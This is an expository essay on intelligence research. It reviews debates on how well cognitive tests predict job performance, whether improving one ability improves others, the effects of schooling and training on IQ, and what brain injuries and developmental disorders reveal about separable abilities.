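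Sackett and colleagues accepted the first correction but rejected the second. None of the employers in these studies had used the test scores to hire anyone. For the range of scores to have narrowed as much as Hunter assumed, the employers' hiring methods would have had to correlate at least 0.80 with the test, but the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods was around 0.50. They combined these studies with European ones, made no correction for range, and estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31. At that level, about 26 percent of the same top scorers would be below-average workers.

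Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, object that Hunter based his correction on a comparison of the spread of scores in each study with the spread in the working population, rather than simply assuming it. They add that the range among employees can narrow when poor workers lose their jobs, excellent ones are promoted, or top candidates turn down offers. They recommend estimates that rise with the complexity of the job, from 0.39 for unskilled work to 0.74 for professional and managerial work. The observed correlations are 0.13 and 0.32, so the corrections account for more than half of each estimate.

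In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues applied Hunter's method to newer studies of the same test, covering about 38,000 people. They estimated that scores varied only 6 percent more among applicants than among employees, whereas Hunter's estimate was about 50 percent. Other researchers had reexamined the reports behind Hunter's data and also found that the range of scores had narrowed much less than he estimated. After an adjustment for the difference between applicants and the general workforce, their result implies that employees' scores varied 86 percent as much as applicants' did.

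This evidence favors the revision, although making no correction at all probably goes slightly too far. Sackett and colleagues put the correlation in the older government studies at 0.32, and by the formula above, a ratio of 0.86 would raise it to about 0.37. The disagreement continues. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for the continued use of such tests in hiring and admissions.

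Recent studies give still lower figures. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation was 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. At 0.22, about a third of applicants who score 2 standard deviations above average would be below-average workers. One possible reason is that employers now also judge people on teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on cognitive ability. Ones and Viswesvaran are skeptical, because modern jobs also require people to learn more and handle more information.

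Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability*, offer an explanation based on the range of ability. In 649 correlations from four periods, they found that applicants for the same kind of job had become more alike in their test scores. They attribute this to rising education and to employers who require a degree, so much of the sorting happens before anyone applies. If they are right, a test may add little when an employer chooses among graduates, even though ability still matters a great deal for the work itself. The low figure would apply to the employer's decision, but not to randomly chosen adults trying to do the job.

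Supervisors' ratings may also miss part of what ability contributes. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) question whether the ratings measure performance well, and argue that ability improves work largely by helping people acquire job knowledge. Sackett, Berry and colleagues agree that the ratings may have flaws, but point out that most of the evidence on every hiring method depends on them, including the evidence behind the old figure of 0.51. They also cite a finding that ability predicted people's skill at aiming and firing a handgun better than it predicted supervisors' overall ratings of them. A year's rating depends partly on how hard someone usually tries, whereas a short, observed task shows what they can do when trying hard.

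General tests are more useful for predicting how well people learn. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022), in *Attention control and process overlap theory*, rank *g* among the best predictors of academic achievement. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describe ability as a very strong predictor in higher education and job training, and as the best one available for jobs that require long and expensive training. A common estimate of its correlation with training success is 0.56, but that includes the same kind of large correction for narrowed range. Sackett, Berry and colleagues found no narrowing at all in the newer government studies of trainees, so the true figure is probably lower. Among college students, prior selection does lower the correlation between test scores and grades, as it did at Columbia in Spearman's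 day.

For people who already know the job, tests of the work itself predict performance at least as well as general tests do. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the correlation with job performance at 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.33 for samples of the work, such as having a mechanic repair an engine. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, had the highest average correlation, 0.42, although it mostly ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 across settings. When the researchers combined six selection methods, dropping the general ability test lowered the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.56. An employer who needs an accountant will usually learn more from an accounting test than from a vocabulary test, even though vocabulary is the better measure of *g*.

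## Does improving one ability improve the others?

A correlation between pupils' arithmetic and vocabulary scores does not show whether teaching a pupil more arithmetic would also improve their vocabulary. Beck, Hawks and Graham (2025) point out in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Coupling* that almost everything known about how cognitive domains are linked comes from comparisons between people. To learn whether improving one ability improves the others, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or train them in one ability and test them on others.

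### Abilities that decline together

Most adults gradually lose memory, speed and reasoning ability, some much faster than others. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019), in *Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood*, combined 22 datasets on more than 30,000 people and found that those who decline quickly in one ability tend to decline quickly in the others. On average, the abilities shared 60 percent of the variation in people's rates of change. If every ability shared that much, the rates for any two would correlate 0.6. The shared portion rose from about 45 percent at age 35 to about 70 percent at 85, and it was no lower in studies that controlled carefully for dementia.

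Correlations between adults' scores at a single moment could be left over from childhood, when each person's home and school shaped all their abilities. Correlated decline suggests causes that continue into adulthood. Initial scores had almost no correlation with later change (−0.04), so the correlated decline isn't simply a result of where people started. The pattern also extends to knowledge, which tends to grow for much of adulthood. The Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge* describes a later study by some of the same researchers, in which the people who lost least in memory and reasoning gained most in knowledge.

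Among the Cypriot schoolchildren described earlier, by contrast, gains in different areas were practically unrelated. Part of the reason may be that the adult studies typically lasted six years or more, which gives real differences time to become larger than the errors in the scores. The adult figures are still rough. Tucker-Drob and colleagues calculate that the estimates of shared change were typically only about 7 percent as precise as the estimates of how closely people's levels of different abilities were related.

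Abilities can decline together even if losing one doesn't damage the others. Poor circulation, for example, could impair memory and reasoning separately. Age is another possible common cause. Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues (2014) note in *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* that most earlier studies had mixed people of different ages. In a group that includes both 60-year-olds and 85-year-olds, rates of decline will correlate partly because the oldest people are declining faster in every ability.

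### Does a large vocabulary help reasoning grow?

Two abilities can grow together because one helps the other or because something else helps both. Psychologists try to separate these possibilities with a latent change score model. It treats each person's second score as the first score plus a change, and then accounts for the change:

change in reasoning = β × first reasoning score + γ × first vocabulary score + remainder

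β is usually negative, because people with high first scores tend to improve less. The coupling, γ, shows whether people with larger vocabularies gain more in reasoning than others who started with the same reasoning score. A matching equation describes the change in vocabulary. If vocabulary and reasoning both grow for reasons unrelated to the starting scores, this growth appears as a correlation between the remainders in the two equations, not as a coupling.

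*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) used this model to compare three theories. In the first, vocabulary and reasoning both grow because *g* grows, with no direct links between them. In Cattell's investment theory, people use reasoning to acquire knowledge, so only the coupling from reasoning to vocabulary should be positive. Mutualism, which *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (2006) proposed to explain the positive manifold, predicts positive coupling in both directions.

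The researchers gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a set of pattern puzzles, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. The mutualism model fitted best by a wide margin. The coupling from vocabulary to gains in reasoning was 0.20, and from reasoning to gains in vocabulary it was 0.14. Squaring these figures gives about 4 and 2 percent of the variation in gains, so most of the differences in how much people improved had other sources.

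Kievit and his coauthors expected stronger couplings in younger children, whose abilities are growing faster. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, with 227 children who took the same kinds of test at about 6, 7 and 8 years old. The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33 over the first year and 0.45 over the second. The coupling from reasoning to vocabulary was 0.22 and 0.28, not clearly stronger than among the adolescents. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports couplings between 0.13 and 0.28 from age 7 to 13, in a sample that included children with language disorder.

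Learning more words could plausibly improve a child's reasoning. A larger vocabulary may make it easier to break a puzzle into rules and keep those rules in mind. A teacher may also notice the child's vocabulary and move her to a more demanding class, where her reasoning improves. If this were the only reason, a child who secretly memorized a dictionary would gain nothing in reasoning, because no adult would respond to her larger vocabulary.

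### A dispute over regression to the mean

The couplings may not reflect any influence. Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, explain the problem with two dart players. A professional who averages 26 points and a beginner who averages 16 both happen to score 15. In the next round, the professional will probably score about 11 points higher and the beginner about 1 point higher, although neither has become better at darts. Among players with equal first scores, being a professional therefore "predicts" improvement.

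The same could happen with vocabulary and reasoning. If two pupils have equal reasoning scores but one has a much larger vocabulary, she is more likely than the other to have scored below her actual reasoning ability, because the two abilities are correlated. Her reasoning score will tend to rise at the next test even if her reasoning doesn't improve.

Sorjonen and colleagues reanalyzed the 2017 data without holding the first reasoning score constant, and the link between vocabulary and gains in reasoning fell from 0.20 to −0.02. They also ran the analysis backward in time, which turns gains into losses. If one ability really improved the other, the estimates should then have changed sign, but they stayed slightly positive and were too small to distinguish from zero. Average scores also grew little between the two tests, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in reasoning and a twentieth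 in vocabulary.

However, the reanalysis doesn't rule out a real effect. Pupils near the top of a test have little room to improve and tend to have large vocabularies. This can hide a real benefit of vocabulary unless we hold the first score constant. In the 2017 data, the coupling of 0.20 nearly cancels with an opposite effect of −0.23 through the first reasoning score. The disagreement is about what causes that opposite effect. The coupling is probably an illusion if the cause is mostly luck evening out between tests, but it may be real if the cause is mostly pupils reaching the test's ceiling. Kievit and colleagues attribute the opposite effect to both.

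The study of younger children answers part of the objection. Kievit and colleagues allowed for measurement error and got nearly the same result. But their correction used the tests' internal consistency, which reflects how well the items within one sitting agree, not how much a child's performance varies from day to day. They also simulated 1,000 datasets in which *g* alone drove development, and their method correctly preferred the *g* model in 999 of them. But they did not simulate the situation that worries Sorjonen and his colleagues, in which two separate abilities are correlated but have no effect on each other.

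Even with better measurement, an unmeasured third cause could affect both abilities. Suppose that when parents read to their children, the children's vocabulary improves at age 5 and their reasoning improves at age 7. Vocabulary would then predict later growth in reasoning without contributing to it. The remainders in the two equations correlated 0.10 among the adolescents and 0.30 among the younger children, which suggests that something other than the starting scores affected both abilities.

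Recent studies haven't settled the question. Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025), in *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, analyzed annual tests of German pupils from first to fourth grade. Cognitive ability predicted later mathematics scores, but the effects of mathematics scores on later cognitive ability were all below 0.20, the researchers' threshold for practical relevance. Of the 1,726 pupils who began the study, only 366 had complete data, and the analysis did not separate lasting differences between children from changes within each child.

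Ren and colleagues did attempt that separation in a 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren, and concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations strengthen each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, could not obtain the data, so they simulated data with the same correlations. The type of model Ren and colleagues had used again gave a positive effect of associative learning on later reasoning (0.29). A latent change score model that did not hold the first score constant gave −0.01, and a model with no influence between the abilities fitted the simulated data very well. When models that fit equally well disagree this much, researchers cannot learn whether one ability helps another by observing children, and have to change one of the abilities to find out.

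### What an extra year of school improves

Schooling is the largest such change, and most people go through it. People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests. Schooling may raise their scores, but abler pupils also stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies that tried to separate these two explanations, with more than 600,000 participants. Its results are in IQ points, and 15 points equal one standard deviation.

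| How the studies isolated the effect | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|
| Compared people with equal earlier test scores but different amounts of schooling | 1.2 points |
| Compared people before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 points |
| Compared children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 points |

The legal changes provide the most convincing evidence, because pupils did not choose the extra schooling. Norway, for example, introduced two more compulsory years at different times in different municipalities, and young men's scores at their military examination rose by about 3.7 points per year of school. Gains from such laws showed no sign of fading by age 71. But these results apply mainly to pupils who would otherwise have left school early, and may not hold for everyone. The estimate of 5.2 points comes from comparing children in adjacent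 school years, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed such children into adulthood.

Even the lowest estimate may be too high, for much the same reason that the couplings are in doubt. A test at age 10 measures ability at 18 imperfectly, so among people with equal childhood scores, those who went to university were probably somewhat abler before they enrolled. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in data on Britons born in 1970. They also corrected for the adult test being too easy to distinguish among high scorers. They estimated a gain of 0.4 IQ points per year of higher education, compared with the usual estimate of about 1. The adult test measured only numeracy, which they treated as equivalent to intelligence.

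Schooling could raise IQ scores by raising *g* or by teaching several of the skills tested. If it raised *g*, scores on every test should improve in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) examined these explanations in 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about age 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. It compared a model in which schooling affected scores only through *g*, one in which it also affected some tests directly, and one with only direct effects.

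The model with only direct effects fitted best. Schooling was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story. It had no detectable link to the other three, which tested holding and rearranging digits, letters or positions in memory. This is evidence against a general improvement, but it isn't strong, because the three models were almost indistinguishable on the usual measures of overall fit and the participants had taken only one test in childhood. Almost sixty years of work, illness and aging also separated that test from the later ones.

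An effect on seven of ten tests is also broad. The seven included pattern puzzles and arranging blocks to match a design, which schools don't normally teach. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob likewise found gains beyond what schools teach. In the studies of school-entry dates, an extra year of school added 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. They could not determine whether *g* had risen, because most of the studies reported individual tests. Whether *g* rises may not matter much to a pupil, since years of varied lessons can improve many abilities without any one of them improving the rest.

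### Training one ability at a time

Training experiments are closer to the teacher's idea of assigning extra physics to improve Latin. Many have targeted working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, because reasoning depends on it. In the n-back task, a common exercise, people see or hear a series of items and respond whenever one matches the item a fixed number of steps earlier. Improvement on other memory tasks would be called near transfer, and improvement in reasoning or language would be called far transfer.

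The choice of comparison group matters because people who train for weeks may try harder at the final tests, expecting to have improved. A passive control group, which only takes the tests, has no such expectation. An active control group spends the time on another activity, ideally one that seems just as likely to help. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* used an easier version of the training that didn't get harder as people improved. This version keeps the materials the same, but may be less motivating than a different task that becomes harder.

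The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Giovanni Sala review their meta-analyses of such experiments in *Cognitive Training*. Working-memory training, music lessons, video games and games that involve physical exercise produced almost no far transfer, meaning that people who trained did practically no better on unlike tasks than active control groups, who spent the time on something else. Too few chess studies had an active control group for a firm estimate, but the few available also suggest no far transfer. Chess players may score well on other tests, but that is a poor reason to teach children chess to improve their mathematics.

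A meta-analysis of meta-analyses by Sala and colleagues covered healthy children and adults as well as children with learning disabilities. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* draws on it to reject claims that working-memory training improves reasoning, cognitive control or language. Even near transfer can be limited to tasks very similar to the trained one. According to *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity*, a meta-analysis of n-back training found noteworthy improvement only on other n-back tasks. The same review cites an analysis in which the type of control group didn't affect the results, so researchers don't entirely agree on how much expectations inflate results.

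These experiments are evidence that a few weeks of exercises will not raise general ability, but they are weaker evidence against mutualism. Gains in reasoning vary less than reasoning scores do, so a coupling of 0.20 means that an extra standard deviation of vocabulary adds about 0.1 standard deviations to reasoning over a year and a half. If that effect were entirely causal, a program that raised vocabulary by half a standard deviation would improve reasoning by about 0.05 standard deviations. An ordinary training experiment would be very unlikely to detect an effect that small, although small effects in both directions could add up over childhood.

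### What coaching does to a score

Without far transfer, practicing for a test makes the score less informative about other abilities. The arithmetic test from the previous section has a loading of 0.7 on *g* and correlates 0.49 with vocabulary. People who score 2 standard deviations above average on it without special preparation average 0.98 standard deviations above the mean in vocabulary. If a pupil scores 2 after coaching that raised her arithmetic score by one standard deviation and changed nothing else, she would have scored 1 without it, so the best prediction for her vocabulary is 0.49. Her chance of being below average in vocabulary is about 29 percent, compared with 13 percent for someone who scored 2 without coaching.

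The score may still be accurate about arithmetic, because the pupil can do those sums. It is misleading only as a measure of her other abilities. If the coaching had worked entirely by raising *g*, *g* would have risen by 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 standard deviations. Her vocabulary would then have risen by 0.7 × 1.43 = 1 standard deviation, as much as her arithmetic. Training experiments have failed to find this kind of far transfer.

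When everyone gains the same amount from coaching, the order of the pupils and the correlation with vocabulary stay the same. A tester then only has to compare the coached pupils with each other. Unequal gains are a bigger problem. Suppose a random half of the pupils gain one standard deviation and the rest gain nothing. The variance of the arithmetic scores rises from 1 to 1.25, while their covariance with vocabulary stays the same. The correlation falls from 0.49 to 0.49 / √1.25 = 0.44, and the arithmetic test's loading on *g* falls from 0.70 to 0.63.

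That loss is much larger among the high scorers. A coached pupil needs an uncoached level of only 1 to score 2, and about four and a half times as many pupils are at level 1 as at level 2. About 82 percent of the pupils who score 2 have therefore been coached. The average uncoached level of all pupils who score 2 is 1.18, so a tester who doesn't know who was coached should expect their average vocabulary score to be 0.58, not 0.98.

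Researchers sometimes try to tell whether *g* has risen by checking which tests improved most. Average scores on intelligence tests rose through much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, who found that the abilities that improved tended to have lower loadings on *g*. If a rise in *g* were the only cause, the tests with the highest loadings should have improved most.

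The pattern doesn't rule out some rise in *g*, however. Suppose *g* rises by half a standard deviation. Scores would then rise by 0.4 standard deviations on a test with a loading of 0.8, and by 0.2 on a test with a loading of 0.4. If practice adds another 0.1 to the first and 0.5 to the second, the totals are 0.5 and 0.7. Scores rise more on the test with the lower loading, even though *g* has risen. Scores on tasks that nobody practiced would be more informative, because learning the test would not raise them.

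## Can one ability be lost or lacking while the rest stay intact?

In training experiments, researchers improve one ability and check whether others improve too. After a brain injury, they can check whether losing one ability weakens the others. A stroke, for example, can destroy an ability within hours. When an injury removes one ability and spares the others, the pattern is called a dissociation, and it is evidence against a single general capacity.

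### Fodor's modules and massive modularity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's modules typically have nine features, though he did not require every module to have all of them. He thought the most important was a module's limited access to the person's knowledge, described earlier. A module also handles one kind of input, works fast, and runs whether or not the person wants it to. A listener can't help hearing the words in a familiar language, for example. A module's outputs are simple, and the person mostly can't become aware of its intermediate steps. It has its own brain circuits, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on its own timetable.

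He thought that reasoning can draw on anything a person knows. A juror deciding whether a witness lied may need train timetables, the weather report or anything else she knows, so a system with a small, fixed store of information could not make that judgment.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby disagree. They argue that natural selection favored separate solutions to separate problems, such as choosing a mate or avoiding poison, and that a general-purpose learner would face too many possibilities to solve any of them in time. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which people see four cards and pick the ones that could show that an if-then rule has been broken. Usually fewer than a quarter succeed when the rule concerns letters and numbers. About three-quarters succeed when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be of legal age, although the logic is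 the same.

Critics reply that the drinking version also changes the task, because people have to find who is breaking the rule rather than decide whether the rule is true. That objection does not apply to a later experiment, in which Stone, Cosmides, Tooby and colleagues (2002) tested R.M., a man with damage to both temporal lobes and the underside of the frontal lobes. He solved 70 percent of problems about people who might have neglected a safety precaution, but only 39 percent of those about people who might have cheated in an exchange. Uninjured people did about equally well on both kinds. This is good evidence that the two kinds of reasoning differ in some way, but it comes from one patient.

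Fodor also objected that something has to recognize that a situation is an exchange before a module for detecting cheating can deal with it, and whatever does this must handle a wider range of inputs than the module. Researchers also disagree about what "module" means. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define a module by its specialized function and drop requirements such as automatic operation. *Back to the Fodor-modules* objects that such definitions are uninformative. The objection has some force, because few researchers doubt that the mind has specialized parts. They disagree about how independently those parts work, and brain injuries provide evidence about that.

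### The logic of double dissociation

Suppose a patient has a good memory after a stroke but can no longer calculate. The two abilities may be separate, or both may rely on a single capacity and the arithmetic test may be harder, so that mild damage shows up there first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for another patient who can calculate but has a poor memory. The pair is called a double dissociation, and a difference in difficulty alone can't easily explain both cases.

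Damage to a single shared capacity can sometimes leave two patients with opposite strengths. Suppose mild damage leaves one patient with 80 percent on a memory test and 60 percent on an arithmetic test, while severe damage leaves another with 20 percent and 40 percent. The first patient scores higher on memory than on arithmetic and the second does the reverse, but the first outscores the second on both tests. To rule out this explanation, researchers need two patients who each outperform the other on one of the tests.

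Selection is a bigger problem. If arithmetic and vocabulary correlate 0.49 in healthy people, as in the earlier example, the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.49) = 1.01. Among 1,000 uninjured people, about 24 would score at least two standard deviations higher in arithmetic than in vocabulary, and about 24 would show the reverse. A researcher who screened 1,000 patients and published the most uneven case in each direction would appear to have found a double dissociation even if the injuries had affected neither ability. The best case studies avoid this by reporting losses too severe to be ordinary unevenness.

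Even a genuine double dissociation can arise without two separate modules. In 1993 the psychologists David Plaut and Tim Shallice described an artificial neural network that they had trained to produce the meanings of written words. Damage to one set of connections mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, and severe damage to another set mainly impaired its performance on concrete ones, although the network used both sets for every word. In simulations by Bullinaria and Chater in 1995, double dissociations in unspecialized networks tended to disappear as the networks grew, which suggests that small networks exaggerate such effects. A double dissociation is therefore evidence that two abilities do not depend equally on all the same things, but it doesn't establish that each has its own part of the brain.

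### Reasoning and calculating without language

Many philosophers have thought that people reason in language. Aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, allows a test of that idea. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with extensive damage to the left hemisphere and almost no remaining grammar:

| | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
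| Spoken sentences understood (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences understood (of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Addition (of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction (of 20) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication (of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division (of 20) | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

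None of the men could reliably distinguish "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but all could distinguish 59 − 13 from 13 − 59. They did the sums without translating them into words. S.A. could add three-digit numbers on paper, yet he matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits only 46 percent of the time. Their arithmetic may still have suffered. S.O. solved only 11 of 20 divisions, although he had been a university professor with advanced training in mathematics.

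Two decades later, at age 78, S.A. took part in another study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026). He and a 50-year-old man, G.S., saw lists of numbers before and after a transformation, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. S.A. solved 19 of 25 problems and G.S. 39 of 40, in line with people without aphasia. On a set of pattern puzzles they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

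Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults. Language regions responded only slightly more when people had to find a rule than when they applied a known one, and no more to difficult syllogisms than to easy ones. The two patients could not take the syllogisms because they are written in sentences. The evidence that deduction survives aphasia therefore comes from the pattern puzzles, which also require other kinds of reasoning.

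Studies of larger groups of patients, however, suggest that people with aphasia also tend to do worse on some reasoning and arithmetic tasks. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people with aphasia and 23 without it, all of whom had had a left-hemisphere stroke. When they had to arrange pictures into a story, those with aphasia averaged 35 percent and the others 61 percent. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that stroke patients with more severe aphasia were worse at exact arithmetic, though not at estimating quantities.

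Kean and colleagues explain such correlations by anatomy, because strokes that damage the language regions often damage neighboring regions with other functions. In Baldo's study, the people with aphasia had injuries about four times as large as those of the others, and a statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this difference. Compared with healthy people of their age, 13.5 percent of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at arranging pictures, fewer than the 18.9 percent who were impaired at spotting what was missing from a picture, a task the researchers had chosen because it needs less reasoning.

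S.A. and G.S. are evidence that an adult can reason well with almost no grammar. But they are not typical of people with aphasia, and someone with severe aphasia probably has some other impaired abilities too.

### Which damage lowers fluid intelligence?

If language regions do not support reasoning, other regions must. The leading candidate is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions in both hemispheres that become more active as many kinds of task get harder. Parts of this network lie right next to language regions, so even if frontal damage lowers intelligence, we can't tell from that alone whether the network or the language regions matter.

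Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, mapped both networks in healthy volunteers and then calculated how much of each network 80 patients had probably lost. They compared the damage with the patients' estimated loss of fluid intelligence and with their verbal fluency, measured by how many words they could produce for a given letter in a minute. The researchers first removed the part of fluency that fluid intelligence predicted. These are the correlations, where a negative number means that more damage goes with worse performance:

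| Damage to | Fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language network | 0.04 | −0.28 |

This is a double dissociation across a whole group, so it doesn't depend on two unusual people. The correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation. The study also excluded people with obvious aphasia, whose language was most impaired, and this could hide a link between language and reasoning.

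Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, reached a different conclusion after testing 227 patients and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal injuries did badly on Raven's matrices, especially those with injuries on the right, and damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference. But the two studies measured network damage differently. Woolgar and colleagues estimated how much of the network a patient had lost, whereas Cipolotti and colleagues calculated what share of the injury fell inside it. On the second measure, a tiny injury wholly inside the network scores higher than a huge one that destroys half the network but also extends outside it. Cipolotti and colleagues also compared patients with and without any damage to the network, but only 23 of the 176 patients with scans had none.

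The importance of the right frontal lobe seems more secure. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, linked the same region to analogies, deductions and Raven's matrices in 247 patients. But studies of *g* itself, which use broader sets of tests, tend to implicate the left hemisphere. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, found this in 473 patients, even though about half of their tests were visual. They could not tell whether *g* depends more on the left hemisphere or only appears to because almost every test requires some language.

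Researchers have not agreed on where general ability resides, or whether it resides in one place. In Kean and colleagues' scans, the multiple-demand network responded to finding rules and solving pattern puzzles, but not to the difficulty of syllogisms, so even a network involved in so many tasks doesn't take part in all reasoning. It may still explain a good deal. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarizes studies in which patients with frontal injuries did badly at sorting cards by a changing rule. Their loss of fluid intelligence accounted for that whole deficit, but not for their difficulty in juggling several tasks at once.

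### Disorders that begin in childhood

Some children grow up with one ability far below or above the rest. Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of about 26 genes on one copy of chromosome 7, lowers IQ to an average of about 55 to 60. Many people with the syndrome still speak fluently and recognize faces well, but struggle to copy a simple pattern with blocks. The linguist Steven Pinker contrasted them with children who have poor grammar but normal intelligence, and presented the two groups as a double dissociation caused by genes.

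The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected to treating these children like adults with brain injuries. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992) and later work, she argued that modules are largely a product of development. An infant's brain has only weak biases toward certain kinds of input, and its regions specialize gradually through use. Unlike an injury in adulthood, which removes a part from a system that has already formed, a genetic disorder is present while the system is forming, so a slight early difference can alter many abilities, some more visibly than others. An adult with Williams syndrome is therefore unlikely to have an otherwise normal mind with an impaired spatial module.

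In 1999 Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested this by comparing people with Williams syndrome to people with Down syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome had better vocabularies than those with Down syndrome but were worse with numbers. Toddlers in the two groups were equally delayed in vocabulary, and those with Williams syndrome were better at telling two objects from three. If genes had simply spared a language module and damaged a number module, the toddlers should have shown the adult pattern. Karmiloff-Smith also argued that people with Williams syndrome recognize faces by their separate features rather than as wholes, so they can score normally on a test while using an abnormal method. That claim is less secure, because other researchers have found that people with the syndrome do process faces as wholes.

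Reading is a clear example of specialization through learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading module to have evolved. Yet damage to a small region of the left hemisphere can leave a literate adult able to speak and write but not to read. Therefore, an adult losing one ability while keeping others does not prove that the lost ability evolved separately.

The age at injury also matters. Newport and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had lost left-hemisphere language regions to a stroke around birth grew up with normal language, which they processed in the matching regions on the right. Abilities that work separately in adults may have depended on each other earlier in life. Varley and colleagues acknowledge that language might help a child learn mathematics that the adult can still do after losing language. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman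 known as Chelsea, who had no access to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on Raven's matrices. She had probably also missed much of what other children learn at school and from conversation, so her case can't isolate the effect of language.

Dyslexia, a severe difficulty in learning to read, and dyscalculia, a severe difficulty in learning arithmetic, often occur together. In a 2010 study of about 2,600 primary school children, Landerl and Moll found that those with marked difficulty in reading, spelling or arithmetic were four to five times as likely as children in general to have difficulty in another of the three. An ordinary correlation between the abilities is enough to explain most of this overlap. If reading and arithmetic scores follow bell curves and correlate 0.5, about 27 percent of the children in the bottom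 7 percent for reading will also be in the bottom 7 percent for arithmetic. That is about four times the usual rate, but nearly three-quarters of the poor readers will still be outside the bottom group in arithmetic.

Dyslexia and dyscalculia seem to have different immediate causes. In 2009 Landerl and colleagues found that children with dyslexia had trouble handling the sounds of words, those with dyscalculia had trouble comparing and counting quantities, and those with both disorders had both problems. The genes described earlier, which affect several abilities, may make the two disorders more likely to occur together.

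Savants have an outstanding skill alongside a disability. Christopher, whom the linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied for years, could not live independently and did poorly on most nonverbal tests, but could use more than 15 languages to some degree. Such people are an extreme example of how little one score can reveal. Their skills may still be partly related to general ability. Howlin and colleagues (2009) studied 137 autistic people and found that over a quarter had a savant skill or an exceptional score on part of an intelligence test, but nobody with a nonverbal IQ below 50 had a savant skill. Many savants also spend years practicing little else, which improves that skill without improving others, as coaching does.

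### Why dissociations and correlations can coexist

People with long arms tend to have long legs, because the same genes and childhood nutrition affect both. Someone can still lose an arm and keep both legs, which shows that the limbs are separate parts. The correlation describes only how limb length varies among uninjured people.

Mental abilities can be both correlated and separable because tests use overlapping sets of parts. Suppose that reading depends on parts A, B and C, and arithmetic on B, C and D. If the parts vary equally and independently among healthy people, and each test score is the sum of its three parts, the two scores have a strong correlation of 2/3, or 0.67, because they share two parts. An injury that destroys B harms both abilities. One that destroys A ruins reading but spares arithmetic, and one that destroys D does the opposite, a pattern neurologists call a double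 dissociation.

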